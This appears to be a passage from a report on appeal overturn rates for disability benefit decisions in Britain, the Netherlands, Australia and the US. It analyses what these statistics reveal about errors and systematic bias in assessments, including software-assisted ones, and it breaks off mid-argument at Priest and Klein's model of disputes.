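# Appeal Overturn Rates as Evidence of Misalignment in Automated Benefit Assessments

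## How benefit decisions are made and challenged

Officials apply a test to decide who qualifies for a disability benefit and for how much, often with help from software and contracted medical examiners. A person who disagrees with the result can ask someone else to review it. The overturn rate is the share of appeals decided at a stated stage that change the original decision. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the rate was 67% in April to June 2026 for hearings about Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit to which about 4 million people in England and Wales are entitled.

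Whether a figure like that is evidence that the assessments are bad, or bad in a particular direction, depends on who appeals, what a tribunal decides and what counts as an error.

### A PIP claim from form to tribunal

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which contributes to the extra costs of disability regardless of the claimant's finances or whether they have a job. When someone with a long-term health condition registers a new claim, DWP sends them a questionnaire headed "How your disability affects you", which they return with any supporting evidence they have. DWP then refers the case to an assessment provider, a company that the state pays to examine claimants and write the report DWP uses to make its decision.

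Under DWP's *PIP assessment guide part 1* (November 2024), a health professional at the company then reads the file and either assesses it on paper or holds a consultation by telephone, by video or face to face. The assessment covers 12 everyday activities, ten under the "daily living" component (such as preparing food, washing, reading and mixing with other people) and two under "mobility". Each activity has a set of descriptors, which are scored statements of increasing difficulty. The health professional picks one descriptor per activity, justifies the choice from the evidence, and sends DWP a report that also covers the claimant's medical history and outlook. A claimant needs eight points on a component to get its standard rate and twelve to get its enhanced rate. Someone with seven daily living points gets nothing for daily living, so a different view of a single activity can turn a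 refusal into an award.

A DWP case manager, not the company, makes the decision after considering whether the evidence supports the suggested descriptors. The health professional and the case manager do not talk directly; queries go through a separate DWP manager. The case manager therefore learns about the consultation mostly from the written report, so much depends on record accuracy, meaning how closely the written assessment matches what the claimant said, showed and submitted. According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the median new claim took 18 weeks from registration to decision in April 2026.

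If the case manager refuses the claim, the claimant must ask for a mandatory reconsideration before appealing. A different DWP case manager then reviews all the evidence, gathers more if that seems useful, and may reach a different decision. For new claims, this took a median of 43 days in April 2026. If the refusal stands, the claimant can appeal to an independent tribunal.

Not every appeal reaches a hearing. The claimant may withdraw, or the tribunal may strike the case out. DWP may also change the decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing, which makes the appeal lapse. A lapsed appeal is a win for the claimant, but it does not appear in the hearing statistics. The tribunal hears the remaining appeals and either upholds DWP's decision or overturns it. The social security appeals that the tribunal closed in April to June 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average. With the earlier stages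 included, challenging a decision all the way to a tribunal ruling can easily take more than a year.

### The Dutch and Australian routes

Dutch employees who still cannot work fully after two years of illness can claim under the WIA, a compulsory loss-of-earnings insurance run by the benefits agency UWV. Someone who disagrees with UWV's decision must first file an objection (bezwaar) with UWV itself, and can then appeal to a court (beroep). *Oplossingsgerichte bezwaarbehandeling in de Algemene wet bestuursrecht* (Marseille and Wever, 2022) describes this order as the general rule in Dutch administrative law. As in Britain, the agency can change its decision before the hearing, and UWV's *Werkproces Beroep* (2019) requires it to do so as soon as the appeal papers show that the outcome was wrong. An appeal to a higher court must be filed within six weeks of the court's ruling.

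In Australia the first review takes place inside Centrelink, the social security office. According to Victoria Legal Aid, it is done by an authorised review officer, who is more senior and had no earlier part in the case. The claimant can provide new evidence, but usually loses back pay by waiting longer than 13 weeks to ask for the review. The Administrative Review Tribunal will take the case only after this review. Either the claimant or Centrelink can then ask the tribunal for a second review within 28 days, according to Law Handbook SA's *Second Review by the Administrative Review Tribunal*. The tribunal's predecessor, which heard the cases about the Robodebt debt-recovery scheme of 2015 to 2020, also had two tiers. The Australian judge Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explained that the first tier sat in private with only the applicant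 present and did not publish its decisions, while the second heard both sides and usually did publish.

### Merits review and legality review

Most of these stages are merits review, in which the reviewer makes a fresh decision on the facts and the law. In legality review, the reviewer checks only whether the first decision-maker acted within the law. When the evidence would support either of two answers, a merits reviewer who prefers the other one replaces the agency's answer, but a legality reviewer leaves it alone, provided that the agency prepared the decision properly and gave adequate reasons.

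PIP tribunals and both Australian tiers review the merits of a decision. Dutch bezwaar goes further. UWV's *Hoofdstuk 6 Aard en omvang heroverweging* (2022), the agency's guideline on reconsideration, requires staff to ask whether the decision was lawful and then whether another lawful decision would suit the person better. An objection can therefore succeed even if the original decision was lawful. The guideline quotes the explanatory notes to the Dutch statute, whose drafters complained that agencies tend to ask only whether a decision would be upheld in court. However, staff assess entitlement only for the date or period the original decision covered, so new facts count only if they bear on that date or period.

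Beroep is closer to a review of legality. The court judges whether UWV's decision on the objection was lawful. If it was not, the court may settle the matter itself, send it back, or let UWV repair the defect. Sometimes the court overturns a decision because UWV prepared it carelessly. UWV has its lawyers warn claimants who win in this way that a new, careful decision will not always be more favourable, because the court has found fault with the procedure without deciding whether the amount was right. A Dutch court's overturn rate therefore measures something different from the PIP rate.

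### Three kinds of automation

Software can enter this process at several points, and what an appeal reveals about it depends on the job it does.

The simplest kind is a fixed calculation on matched data. A program compares records from two agencies and calculates a sum using a written rule. Robodebt, for example, averaged income from tax records over fortnights and raised debts from the result. Before Robodebt, the department also matched data, but, as Kyrou recounts, a compliance officer manually examined the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A fixed rule makes the same mistake in every case with the same features, so one well-reasoned tribunal decision can in principle expose thousands of wrong ones. Rules in software can also become outdated. *Fouten bij WIA-uitkeringen* (2025), by the Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), describes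 a UWV program for calculating the daily wage behind a WIA benefit. For years it prompted staff to check data that needed no checking, because nobody had updated the prompts to reflect new legislation.

In statistical scoring, a model estimates from past cases how likely a file is to contain an error or fraud, and officials check the files with high scores. The score does not decide anyone's entitlement. But if the model gives one group high scores without good reason, that group will face more corrections and probably lodge more appeals, while equally wrong decisions about other people go unexamined. Each correction may still be legally right, and a tribunal that hears one case at a time does not see the people the model did not select.

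Language models can transcribe a consultation, summarise a bundle of medical letters or draft the assessor's report. Their mistakes differ from case to case. A summary may drop a qualification such as "on a good day", or a draft may contain a statement that the claimant never made. DWP already sets a standard for human assessors that would suit these tools. Assessors who telephone a claimant for further information should write down the questions and answers, keep as closely as possible to the claimant's own words, and read the record back. A tribunal that believes the claimant over the report will correct the award, but nobody will know whether the software or the assessor introduced the mistake unless someone compares the report with a recording.

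### Misalignment, error and harsh law

AI safety researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. An assessment process, meaning its staff, contracts and software together, is misaligned in the same sense if it systematically pursues another goal, such as a spending total or a quota of finished cases, instead of applying the entitlement rules correctly. A contract that pays per report, with weak checks on quality, could cause this without anyone intending it.

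An error is a decision that misapplies the rules to the person's true circumstances. A wrongful refusal gives the person less than the rules provide, and a wrongful award gives more. The error rate is the share of all decisions, appealed or not, that contain an error. Even competent and well-meaning assessors will make some errors of both kinds, so errors alone do not establish misalignment. If their errors go in both directions without a pattern, the process is noisy, and better checking would probably do more good than new incentives.

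Lack of resources is harder to separate from misalignment. When the Algemene Rekenkamer examined a rise in WIA errors between 2020 and 2024, it found overcomplicated rules, staff working with more than ten partly outdated IT systems, an ongoing shortage of insurance physicians, and fewer quality checks during the pandemic. None of these is misalignment, but it also found that UWV and the responsible minister had concentrated heavily on shortening the waiting lists, and it counted this among the reasons the errors persisted for so long. A shortage forces managers to give something up. If they give up accuracy year after year to protect output, staff learn to put output first and the process eventually becomes misaligned, though the point at which this happens is a matter of judgement.

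A harsh law can cause misery even when it is applied correctly. If the law sets the threshold at eight points, refusing a claimant who scores seven is correct, however badly that person needs the money. Under UWV's guideline, staff should use any discretion the rules leave them and may test whether a decision is necessary, suitable and balanced. Where a statute leaves no discretion and has no hardship clause, they may depart from it only in exceptional cases that the legislature did not foresee. The guideline treats a series of undesirable results under one policy as a sign that the policy needs changing. Reversals on grounds of hardship or proportionality are evidence about the rule, but provide little evidence of how faithfully assessors applied it. Robodebt was not a case of a harsh law applied correctly, because the law required the department to use the income people actually received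 in each fortnight.

### The argument from overturn rates

To get from a high overturn rate to misalignment takes three premises:

1. Appealed decisions show what unappealed decisions are like.
2. A reversal means that the first decision was wrong.
3. The errors lean in a direction that the system's rewards explain.

Appealed decisions are an uncertain guide to the rest because people choose whether to appeal partly by the strength of their case. Only 7% of the initial PIP decisions that followed an assessment between 2021 and 2025 went to appeal. Those who did not appeal include people who got what they asked for, people who rightly expected to lose, and people with good cases who were too ill to go on or never realised that the decision was wrong. The overturn rate does not measure the size of each group. Appealed decisions still provide some evidence about the others, because the same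 companies write the reports in both groups and DWP's case managers apply the same descriptors and thresholds. If tribunals keep finding one particular fault, it probably also occurs in the files of people who did not appeal.

There is also some reason to treat a reversal as an error, since a merits tribunal exists to find the right answer, and by the time of a PIP hearing two DWP case managers have usually missed it. But a reviewer may simply know more than the first decision-maker did. DWP reports that in 2019 it began contacting claimants during mandatory reconsideration to collect further evidence, and the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. The original decisions are unlikely to have become so much worse in eleven months. One can still argue that the evidence existed all along and that a good assessment would have found it, since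 DWP's guide tells health professionals to seek further evidence where it would help. A decision overturned on new evidence was often wrong about the claimant's true circumstances, even though it may have been reasonable given the file the case manager had. An error rate should be based on the true circumstances, but blaming the assessor requires showing that the file already pointed the other way or that the assessor should have filled the gap.

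Appeals are worst at testing whether errors lean in one direction, the premise that separates a misaligned process from a merely unreliable one. Suppose that an agency makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 give too little and 50 give too much. People who got too much have no reason to appeal, so if 30 of the underpaid claimants appeal and win, all 30 reversals favour the claimant. The agency then appears to err only by giving too little, although its errors are balanced. DWP's statistics have this asymmetry built in, because "overturned" means revised in the claimant's favour. Showing a real lean requires a count of wrongful awards from another source, such as a random audit, which re-examines decisions whether or not anyone appealed. It also requires evidence that contracts, targets or budgets reward errors in that direction.

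A low overturn rate shows that a system is sound only if people who receive too little notice and appeal, and the reviewer recognises the mistake. In the WIA case, the first condition was not met. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that claimants could hardly check whether their assessment and benefit were correct, and that UWV's own staff did not notice when they made more mistakes. It also concluded that a high official percentage of lawful WIA payments had wrongly reassured UWV's board and the minister.

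## What an overturn rate counts

In November 2026 Baroness Thomas of Winchester, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked the UK government what proportion of PIP assessments tribunals overturn. Baroness Sherlock, answering for DWP on 20 November, put it at 3% of the initial assessment decisions made between April 2021 and March 2026. The Ministry of Justice had published a figure of 67% ten weeks earlier. Both figures are correct, but the 67% is a share of the PIP cases that tribunals closed at a hearing in a single quarter, while the 3% is a share of all first decisions that followed an assessment over five years, including awards that nobody wanted to dispute.

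Campaigners and the department have cited such figures against each other for years. Trussell (2026), a food bank charity, cites a 65% overturn rate at tribunal as a sign that assessment decisions are too often wrong. In Big Issue's *DWP accused of 'denying people their rights'*, a DWP spokesperson answered complaints about refused reconsiderations by saying that most decisions were right, and that of 4.9 million initial decisions up to December 2022, claimants had appealed 9% and tribunals had overturned 4%. Neither figure is an error rate, because the department's counts decisions that never reached a hearing as if they were correct, and the charity's covers only claimants who persisted as far as a hearing.

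### From 3.6 million decisions to 3%

DWP's statistics track initial decisions made from January 2021 to December 2025 through reconsideration and appeal, up to April 2026. Of these 3.6 million decisions, 54% were awards. Claimants asked for 710,000 reconsiderations, and DWP changed the award in 16% of those it completed, or about 110,000. About 240,000 decisions (7%) went to appeal. In 19% of these appeals, or about 46,000, DWP changed the decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing and the appeal lapsed. Tribunals overturned 3% of the 3.6 million initial decisions, or about 108,000. That was 65% of the appeals they decided at a hearing, which implies that they heard roughly 166,000. The other 28,000 or so appeals had been withdrawn, struck out or not yet decided.

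DWP publishes the same figures for award reviews, in which it reassesses an existing award on a set date or after the claimant reports a change. The table shows both sets of percentages as approximate counts.

| January 2021 to December 2025 | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions after an assessment | 3,600,000 | 2,600,000 |
| Reconsiderations requested | 710,000 | 300,000 |
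| Awards changed at reconsideration | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Appeals lodged | 240,000 | 105,000 |
| Appeals lapsed | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| Decisions overturned at a hearing | 108,000 | 26,000 |
| All changes | 264,000 | 153,000 |
| All changes as a share of decisions | 7% | 6% |

Because DWP rounds to whole percentages, the 3% could represent between 90,000 and 126,000 overturned decisions. Allowing for that, DWP and the tribunals together changed roughly 7 to 8% of initial decisions, more than twice the share in the minister's answer. DWP made about three-fifths of the changes, at reconsideration or by letting an appeal lapse, and the 3% includes none of those.

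The total of 264,000 counts changes, and the number of people is somewhat smaller because a claimant who gains a little at reconsideration can still appeal and win more, and is then counted twice. The total may also include reductions, since DWP counts any change to the award at reconsideration and its definition does not exclude them.

Adding up reversals is a more serious error when the numerator and denominator cover different decisions. *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right* (2024) compares 92,200 awards changed at reconsideration and 59,400 overturned on appeal with the 780,000 claims made in 2019/20, which gives 19%. But in England and Wales alone, DWP counted 53,700 PIP decisions overturned at appeal hearings that year, and its count includes award reviews and decisions from earlier years. The 59,400 figure is so close to this that it probably covers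 the same mixture, in which case many of the reversals did not come from the 780,000 claims.

### Refusals as the denominator

Most people who get an award have less reason to appeal than people who get nothing, and some have no reason at all. Among current PIP recipients, 37% receive both components at the enhanced rate, so a tribunal could not give them more. Including them in the denominator lowers any overturn rate.

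DWP refused 46% of the claims it decided after an assessment, or about 1.66 million. The 108,000 decisions overturned at a hearing equal 6.5% of the number of refusals, and all 264,000 changed decisions equal 16%. Both percentages overestimate the share of refusals that DWP or a tribunal reversed, because some of the people who won already had an award and were asking for a higher one. DWP's headline figures do not separate these people from those who had been refused.

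An older set of figures avoids this problem by counting refusals in both the numerator and the denominator. AccessAble's *One in seven rejected PIP claims is overturned, DWP figures show*, a story from Disability News Service, reports that 14% of DWP's rejections in the year to June 2018 were eventually reversed, 8% by DWP at reconsideration and 6% by tribunals. The total had been 8% for claims rejected in the year to June 2015. Asked about this, DWP again quoted overturned decisions as a share of all decisions, which was then 5%, though it accepted that too many decisions were overturned.

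Benefits and Work's *Just 8% of disallowed PIP claims overturned at appeal* reports ministerial figures for nearly the same period. They show that appeals reversed 8% of refusals, up from 5% three years earlier. Lapsed appeals, later hearings or the slightly different year might explain the gap between 6% and 8%. The website argues that if over 70% of appeals succeed and only 8% of refusals are reversed, many people who did not appeal would have won. That depends on how similar those people are to the people who did appeal.

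"Refusal" also needs a definition, because DWP's term "initial assessment decisions" excludes claims it turned down before any assessment, for example because the claimant never returned the form. Between May 2021 and April 2026, about 700,000 new claims ended without an assessment, some because the claimant withdrew.

People who challenge decisions made without an assessment seem to succeed unusually often. DWP changed the award in 28% of the 1.4 million PIP reconsiderations it completed over those five years. Around 400,000 of these did not follow an assessment, and DWP must have changed roughly half of them for the overall rate to reach 28%. Many probably concerned missed deadlines. DWP attributes a jump in changed awards in July 2021 to people it had refused automatically for not returning the form. No health professional had seen these claimants, so reopening their claims is not evidence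 of a poor assessment.

The share of all decisions overturned can still help in comparing groups if the number of appeals is shown beside it. In January 2026 DWP told Parliament that tribunals had overturned 5% of initial decisions made from April 2020 to March 2025 on people whose main condition was sickle cell anaemia, well above the general 3%. These claimants appealed 11% of decisions, compared with 7% for everyone in the later window. About 120 of their 290 appeals (41%) ended in an overturned decision, against about 45% of all appeals on initial decisions. The 5% alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that their appeals succeeded more often. Assessors may still handle this condition worse than others, since poor assessments could have led more claimants to appeal, but the numbers are small.

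### Lapsed and withdrawn appeals

Because lapsed appeals never reach a hearing, DWP can lower the overturn rate at hearings by conceding more appeals beforehand. Suppose 100 people appeal and 70 have winning cases. If all 100 go to a hearing, the overturn rate is 70%. If DWP first concedes 40 of the 70, the tribunal hears 60 cases and overturns 30, so the rate falls to 50% even though the original decisions are the same.

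Figures that DWP gave Parliament in October 2024 show something similar on a smaller scale. They cover PIP appeals of all kinds in England and Wales. They give overturned appeals as a percentage of all appeals cleared in the year, including those that claimants withdrew, so the percentages are lower than the overturn rate at hearings would be.

| Year | Appeals cleared | Lapsed | Overturned at a hearing | Lapsed or overturned |
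| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019-20 | 99,800 | 27% | 54% | 81% |
| 2020-21 | 77,000 | 34% | 48% | 82% |
| 2021-22 | 48,300 | 35% | 42% | 78% |
| 2022-23 | 65,300 | 29% | 47% | 76% |
| 2023-24 | 77,700 | 33% | 44% | 77% |

Over four years, the overturned share fell by ten percentage points but the lapsed share rose by six, so the share of appellants who got a better decision by either route fell by only four. More than half of the apparent improvement in DWP's decisions came from DWP revising them earlier, before the tribunal hearing.

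A lapsed appeal is not always as good for the claimant as a win at a hearing. Disability Rights UK (2023), a disability charity, accepts that lapsing an appeal to avoid an unnecessary hearing is sensible in principle, but considers the process far from straightforward. DWP may offer less than a tribunal would have given. An appeal that lapses on a partial offer still goes into the statistics as a decision changed in the claimant's favour.

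A hearing rate also omits the size of the change. A claimant who moves from seven points to eight counts the same as one who moves from nothing to the maximum. DWP told Parliament that in 2023-24 tribunals took 4,900 people from no award to the enhanced rate of both components. That was 14% of the decisions they overturned, up from 9% in 2019-20. Among lapsed appeals, which DWP conceded itself, the share fell from 11% to 8%. Moves from no award to the maximum deserve separate attention in any audit, because a difference of opinion about one activity cannot explain them.

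Withdrawals can lower a hearing rate. In 2026 *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* changed how it classifies a case that is withdrawn or struck out on the day of the hearing. Such a case could previously count as closed before the hearing and now counts as closed at it. The revision goes back to April 2023 and adds cases to the denominator that cannot have ended in the claimant's favour. If five of every 100 cases closed at a hearing were of this kind, a published rate of 67% would correspond to about 71% of the cases in which the tribunal actually ruled. The revised series is therefore a better comparison for the 67% than the rates printed in older bulletins.

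### Why award reviews look both better and worse

Tribunals overturned 1% of all award reviews and 3% of all initial decisions, so reviews look more reliable by that measure. They look less reliable at hearings, where tribunals overturned 80% of review decisions and 65% of initial ones. DWP also let 45% of review appeals lapse, compared with 19% of appeals on initial decisions. Across lapsed and heard cases together, claimants succeeded in roughly nine out of ten review appeals and a little under three-quarters of appeals on initial decisions.

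The 1% figure is low mainly because few people have anything to contest after a review. Claimants kept some kind of award after 93% of the reviews that involved an assessment. People who do challenge the outcome have a very high success rate.

The law may be one reason. Someone under review has already met the test. In *Lapse of Judgment?*, a 2025 report for the think tank Policy Exchange, Prager complains that tribunals considering a renewal must meet a narrow requirement to show that the claimant's functioning has improved. Prager wants them to be free to consider current entitlement instead. To the extent this requirement decides cases, the 80% reflects the difficulty of justifying a reduction as well as the quality of the assessments.

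The headline figure of 67% covers PIP hearings of every kind, so it also depends on the mix of the two groups. Judging by the counts above, tribunals heard about five appeals on initial decisions for every one on a review. Weighting their overturn rates of 65% and 80% in that proportion gives 67.5%, though the close match is partly luck because the periods differ. If the share of reviews among hearings rose, the headline rate would rise even if neither kind of decision had become any worse.

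The comparison still fails with adverse decisions as the denominator. The 153,000 changes equal 84% of the roughly 180,000 reviews that ended an award altogether, but that percentage is meaningless because the changes also include people whose award DWP had reduced or left as it was.

### Decision date and hearing date

Statisticians can group appeals by when DWP made the decision, when the claimant lodged the appeal or when the appeal ended, and the rate depends on which they choose. For 2022/23, DWP told Parliament in one answer that 22% of appeals had lapsed, and in a later one that 29% had. The number of lapsed appeals was almost the same in both, but DWP divided 18,000 by the 81,000 appeals registered in the year for the first answer, and 19,000 by the 65,300 cleared for the second. When appeals arrive faster than they are cleared, a rate based on registrations will be lower until the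 backlog has gone.

This weakness is acute in the minister's 3%, because that figure groups cases by decision date and includes decisions made up to March 2026. Someone refused by DWP that month would wait about six weeks for a reconsideration, going by the April median, and another 37 weeks for an appeal at the tribunal's average speed. The result would come in January 2027, two months after the minister answered. Until then, the decision counts as not overturned by a tribunal. DWP warns that the totals for recent periods could increase for this reason. Tribunals have so far overturned only 2% of decisions made in 2024 to 2025, but it is too early to read that as progress.

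The backlog makes the delay worse. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* records 129,000 open social security cases at the end of June 2026, 63% more than a year earlier, though the total may be about 5,000 too high. From April to June, the tribunal received about 27,000 PIP appeals and closed about 20,000.

Grouping by hearing date leaves no unfinished cases in the 67%, but given the waiting times, most of the decisions under appeal must date from 2025 or earlier. DWP has become much less generous since then. In the quarter to April 2026 it made an award after 44% of new-claim assessments, down from 50% a year earlier, and in the following quarter new PIP appeals were up by 52%. The 67% can barely reflect yet whether the extra refusals are correct. Even if they are no less accurate than before, more refusals will mean more appeals.

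Grouping cases by decision date is right for judging a change in contracts, guidance or software, because it keeps together the cases that passed through the same process. However, the analyst has to wait until nearly all the appeals have finished. Grouping by hearing date shows what tribunals are doing now.

### Objections and court appeals in the Netherlands

UWV's figures for the WIA raise the same problems in a different procedure. In 2025, UWV upheld 27.2% of objections and rejected 23.4%. Another 44.6% were withdrawn or closed in some other way, and the remaining 5% or so had other outcomes. The overturn rate is therefore 27% of all closed objections, or 54% of those that UWV either upheld or rejected.

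The right figure depends on why people withdrew. Some will have given up or accepted UWV's explanation. Others may have withdrawn because UWV had already offered them what they wanted, the equivalent of a lapsed appeal in Britain. If all of the 44.6% of cases that were withdrawn had ended in a concession, UWV would have given way in 72% of cases, and if none had, in 27%. Without recorded reasons for withdrawal, the true figure could be almost anywhere between the two.

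This also means that UWV's 27% can't be compared directly with the 28% of PIP reconsiderations in Britain that led to a changed award. DWP leaves withdrawn cases out of its calculation, and if UWV did the same, its rate would be nearly twice DWP's.

The Dutch percentages include objections by employers, whose interests may conflict with the claimant's. An employer that bears the cost of a former employee's benefit, directly or through its premiums, gains if UWV lowers the award, so the disabled person may lose money when the employer's objection succeeds. Employers can also contest decisions about their own obligations. According to UWV's *Kwantitatieve informatie 2025*, the agency ordered about 3,700 employers that year to continue paying a sick employee's wages. Unlike DWP's "overturned", "upheld" therefore does not necessarily mean that the claimant gained.

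Courts upheld 23.8% of appeals in 2024 and 41.5% in 2025. The increase could reflect late decisions rather than much worse medical and earnings assessments by UWV, because Dutch law also lets people go to court when an agency has failed to decide on time. The person first sends the agency a notice of default. If two more weeks pass without a decision, a daily penalty starts to run, and the person can appeal directly to the court. Where the deadline has plainly passed, the court will normally uphold the appeal and order UWV to decide, without considering whether the person is entitled to a benefit.

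People certainly had more delays to complain about. Penalty payments for late decisions rose by 44%, from 13,699 to 19,725, though these may not all concern the WIA. UWV received 96,688 WIA applications in 2025 and dealt with 77,349. For much of the year, it had suspended a simplified assessment for applicants aged 60 and over. The number of overdue applications rose from 14,030 to 26,685. The number of new benefits that began as an advance, which UWV can pay while someone waits for an assessment, rose by half to nearly 37,000.

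A modest number of lateness appeals could produce the jump. Suppose that there were no lateness appeals in 2024, that courts upheld all of them in 2025, and that courts upheld 23.8% of ordinary appeals in both years. Lateness appeals would then have to make up 23% of the 2025 rulings to bring the overall rate to 41.5%. If the number of ordinary appeals stayed constant, total rulings would have grown by about 30%.

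Lateness is therefore a plausible explanation, but not an established one. Overdue applications and penalty payments show that more people could have gone to court about a delay, but not how many did. Courts may also have found more faults in UWV's decisions, perhaps because overstretched staff prepared them carelessly. None of the published figures cited here settles the question. Until there is a count of upheld appeals that separates late decisions from disputed ones, the rise from 23.8% to 41.5% should not be used as evidence that WIA assessments got worse. UWV's samples of files are a more direct source on the accuracy of WIA decisions in general.

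### What a published rate must state

A rate is usable as evidence only if its publisher names the stage of review, the denominator and the direction of the changes it counts. The publisher should also say how the rate treats withdrawn, struck-out and conceded cases, and whether its dates are those of decisions or hearings. By that standard, the Ministry of Justice's figure would read: "67% of PIP appeals closed at a hearing in April to June 2026 ended in the claimant's favour. The total includes appeals withdrawn or struck out on the day and excludes those DWP conceded earlier." The minister's figure would read: "By the time of counting, tribunals had overturned 3% of the PIP decisions made after a first assessment between April 2021 and March 2026. Many appeals were still waiting, and DWP's own reversals are excluded."

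Britain could go further and calculate both from the same cases. DWP takes its appeal figures from its own PIP computer system, and warns that they may differ from the courts service's figures because of recording delays and differences in method. Prager recommends a joint case management system for DWP and the courts service. An analyst could then follow each decision from assessment to hearing and count, for any group of claimants, how many challenged their decisions, how many of those challenges DWP conceded, how many claimants gave up and how many won.

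## Estimating the error rate when only some people appeal

If a tribunal overturns 65% of the refusals it hears, the agency could be getting one refusal in ten wrong, or four in ten. We can't tell which from the overturn rate alone, because we also need to know who appeals.

### From wrong refusals to an overturn rate

Consider refusals only, and call a refusal wrong if the person was in fact entitled to the benefit. Five numbers then determine the overturn rate:

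- *e*, the share of refusals that are wrong
- *p*, the chance that a wrongly refused person appeals
- *q*, the chance that a rightly refused person appeals
- *s*, the chance that the tribunal reverses a wrong refusal
- *t*, the chance that it reverses a right one

Overturn rate = [*e* × *p* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *q* × *t*] ÷ [*e* × *p* + (1 − *e*) × *q*]

The first bracket is the number of people who win their appeals, and the second is the number who appeal. The table applies the formula to two invented agencies that each refuse 1,000 people. For both agencies, the tribunal reverses 90% of the wrong refusals it hears and 10% of the right ones. Agency A gets 10% of its refusals wrong, and appeals come from 50% of the people it wrongly refuses and 2.5% of those it rightly refuses. Agency B gets 40% wrong, and appeals come from 16% of the people it wrongly refuses and 5% of those it rightly refuses.

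| Per 1,000 refusals | Agency A | Agency B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 400 |
| Appeals by wrongly refused people | 50 | 64 |
| Appeals by rightly refused people | 22.5 | 30 |
| Successful appeals | 47.25 | 60.6 |
| Overturn rate | 65% | 64% |
| Wrong refusals left uncorrected | 55 | 342 |

Agency B wrongly leaves six times as many people without a benefit as agency A, but its overturn rate is slightly lower. Knowing the number of appeals would not help much, because agency B would have exactly as many appeals and reversals as agency A if its claimants appealed at rates of 12.5% and 3.75%.

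Rearranging the formula gives the share of appeals that come from wrongly refused people as (overturn rate − *t*) ÷ (*s* − *t*). With an overturn rate of 65% and the tribunal described above, that is 55 ÷ 80, or 69%. Estimating the share of all refusals that are wrong also requires the ratio of *p* to *q*, which is how many times as likely a wrongly refused person is to appeal as a rightly refused one.

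| Ratio of *p* to *q* | Share of refusals that are wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 10% |

Quoting an overturn rate as the share of refusals that were wrong assumes that wrongly and correctly refused claimants are equally likely to appeal (a ratio of 1) and that the tribunal never errs. People who dismiss the rate because "only the strong cases appeal" are assuming a high ratio, and they need some evidence that claimants can tell a strong case from a weak one.

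### Bounds without knowing who appeals

Suppose that agency A publishes only its numbers of appeals and reversals, and that tribunals are always right. At least 47 of its 1,000 refusals were wrong, because a tribunal reversed them. At most 975 were wrong, because the tribunal upheld the other 25. The share of refusals that were wrong therefore lies between 4.7% and 97.5%, and no statistical method can narrow that range without an assumption about the people who did not appeal.

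In general, the floor is the share of refusals appealed multiplied by the overturn rate, and the ceiling is the floor plus the share not appealed. Tribunal mistakes shift both figures a little. If the tribunal reverses 90% of wrong refusals and 10% of correct ones, for instance, agency A's floor rises from 47 to 50 because the tribunal wrongly upholds more refusals than it wrongly reverses.

A fairly mild assumption lowers the ceiling on the error rate considerably. If wrongly refused people are at least as likely to appeal as rightly refused ones, wrong refusals cannot be more common among all refusals than among the appealed ones. With an infallible tribunal, the overturn rate then becomes the ceiling, and agency A's range shrinks to between 5% and 65%. But the assumption can fail. A claimant with severe depression may say little at the assessment, be refused because of it, and then be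 too ill to appeal. If that happens often, the unchallenged refusals could be wrong more often than the ones the tribunal saw.

DWP or a tribunal changed 7 to 8% of initial PIP decisions. If each change corrected a real error, the error rate was at least that high, counting errors of all kinds. Published appeal statistics cannot give a useful upper limit.

### Evidence on who appeals

If claimants could judge their own cases well, the ratio of *p* to *q* would be high. Poor information and obstacles that deter people regardless of merit bring the two chances closer together.

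Many PIP claimants give up between reconsideration and appeal. In *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, a report for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, Rizzotti and Tomlinson (2026) found 52 appeals for every 100 reconsiderations that left the award unchanged in 2019–20, and 44 in 2025–26. They estimate that around 30 to 40% of everyone who asks for reconsideration stops at this point. Nobody knows how these people would have fared had they appealed. Rizzotti and Tomlinson note that reconsideration may screen out weak cases, but it may also deter people who had a reasonable chance.

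The success rate at tribunal fell from 76% to 65% over the same six years, when it should have risen if mainly weak cases had dropped out. This is evidence against the idea that claimants sort themselves efficiently, but it is not conclusive. The fall may partly reflect DWP's concessions before the hearing and the new way of counting same-day withdrawals. The rates also compare events in the same year rather than following the same people from stage to stage.

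Delay probably deters some people, as Rizzotti and Tomlinson suggest, though it is unclear whether it deters the wrongly refused more than others. Fear of losing an existing award affects only people who have one. A PIP tribunal can lower an award as well as raise it, so someone who gets the standard rate but should get the enhanced rate risks losing money by appealing. Awards that are too low are therefore likely to reach a tribunal less often than equally mistaken refusals.

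Information and health also matter in American health insurance. Under Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers a fixed monthly amount for each older or disabled person they cover, and the insurers decide whether to approve treatment. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018), a report by the health department's watchdog, relays advocacy groups' view that patients with critical medical problems often find the appeals process confusing and overwhelming. In 2015 the agency that runs Medicare examined 140 insurance contracts and cited 45% of them for denial letters with missing or incorrect information. Patients who don't know why the insurer refused a treatment will struggle to judge whether an appeal is likely to succeed.

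Appeal rates also vary far more than differences in the merits of cases could plausibly explain. In 2016 they ranged from zero to 40.5% across contracts. Eighteen contracts together issued 2.4 million denials and received 1,838 appeals, fewer than one per thousand denials.

### Priest and Klein's model of disputes

Economists have theories about which disputes reach judgment. In the best-known one, Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of the cases that go to trial, whatever the law or the general quality of claims. If that held for benefit appeals, overturn rates would contain almost no information about assessments.

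In the model, each case has a strength, which is a point on a line, and the court's standard is another point on the same line. The plaintiff wins if the case lies at or beyond the standard. Neither side knows the exact strength, so each estimates it with some error and works out a probability that the plaintiff will win. They settle whenever some payment would leave both better off than a trial. A trial therefore happens only if the plaintiff is much more optimistic than the defendant:

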